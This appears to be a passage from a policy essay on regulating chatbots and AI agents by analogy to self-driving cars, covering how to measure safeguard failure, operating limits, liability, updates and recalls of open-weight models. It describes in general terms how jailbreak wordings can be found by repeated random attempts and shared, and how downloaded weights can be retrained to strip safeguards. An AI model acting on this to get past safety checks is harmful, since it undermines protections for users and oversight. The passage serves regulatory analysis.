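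Some users deliberately try to make a chatbot fail, a problem that a self-driving car doesn't face when it encounters a school bus. Suppose a chatbot refuses a banned request in 999 of 1,000 wordings. A program that tries 1,000 randomly chosen wordings has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. If someone posts that wording online, 10,000 people can use it, and nearly all of them may get the banned answer. A low average failure rate therefore doesn't rule out a serious problem. Regulators would need to test both how often ordinary requests get past a safeguard and how much effort it takes to get around it deliberately.

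Misbehavior is harder to count in agents because the useful records may belong to the customer. The developer may see the model's instructions and answers without knowing whether a file was confidential or a payment went to the right person. When a model's weights have been downloaded, nobody has a complete log, so researchers can test their own copy but can't calculate how often other people's copies misbehave.

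### Closing roads to a chatbot

California's DMV could bar Waymo from freeways because freeways have fixed entrances that appear on maps. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to switch off a feature, limit it to adults or block it in one country. Banning a topic is less precise. A developer told to stop its chatbot from giving medical advice would have to decide whether that includes answering a question about sore knees after running. Too broad a restriction blocks useful answers, and people can get around one that is too narrow by rephrasing their questions.

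Operating limits suit agents much better. A company can cut off an agent's internet access, give it a copy of a database instead of the original, or require a person to approve every payment. These limits work even if the model still behaves badly, just as a freeway ban works on a self-driving car that can't recognize traffic cones. But the customer often sets them, so an order to the developer might not be enough.

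The British Act divides responsibility between the company that answers for a car's driving and the licensed operator that runs a service with nobody ready to take the wheel. The minister cannot send the first company a compliance notice over an infraction if the operator's breach of its licensing rules "wholly caused" it, but can if the first company also contributed. A similar rule for AI agents would make the developer answer for the model's conduct unless a customer's breach, such as disabling a required approval step, was the entire cause. China's rules already count companies that offer generative AI to the public through programmable interfaces as service providers.

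### Copies the developer can't update

Waymo could correct every car in its fleet with one release. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o for ChatGPT's users almost as easily. Agents don't all run the same version of a model, because some developers let business customers stay on an older one for months so that the customers' products don't change unexpectedly. A regulator that orders a correction would have to specify whether developers must also withdraw those older versions, and by when.

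A change in behavior is hardest to enforce when a model's weights have been released for download. The developer can publish a retrained model, but it can't make anyone download it, and people who have the old one can keep using and copying it. They can also retrain the new one to bring back the behavior the developer removed. Tesla could report how many of its recalled cars had received an update, but no developer could do the same for downloaded weights, since nobody knows how many copies exist.

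The Chinese standard deals with part of this problem. When a model runs on a phone or other device, the company must activate the service through official channels, send security updates whenever the device is online, and repeatedly remind users who have gone a long time without a major update. These measures could work for an app on a phone, but much less well for a model file that someone has copied to a private server.

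The EU's power to recall a model has the same weakness. A developer could remove the weights from its website and ask hosting sites to do the same, which would slow the spread of new copies but leave existing ones unchanged. For open-weight models, the Commission's power to keep a model off the market is more useful than its recall power, if it acts before the developer releases the weights. The Commission's evaluators would also have to test the model without filters and after attempts to train away its safeguards.
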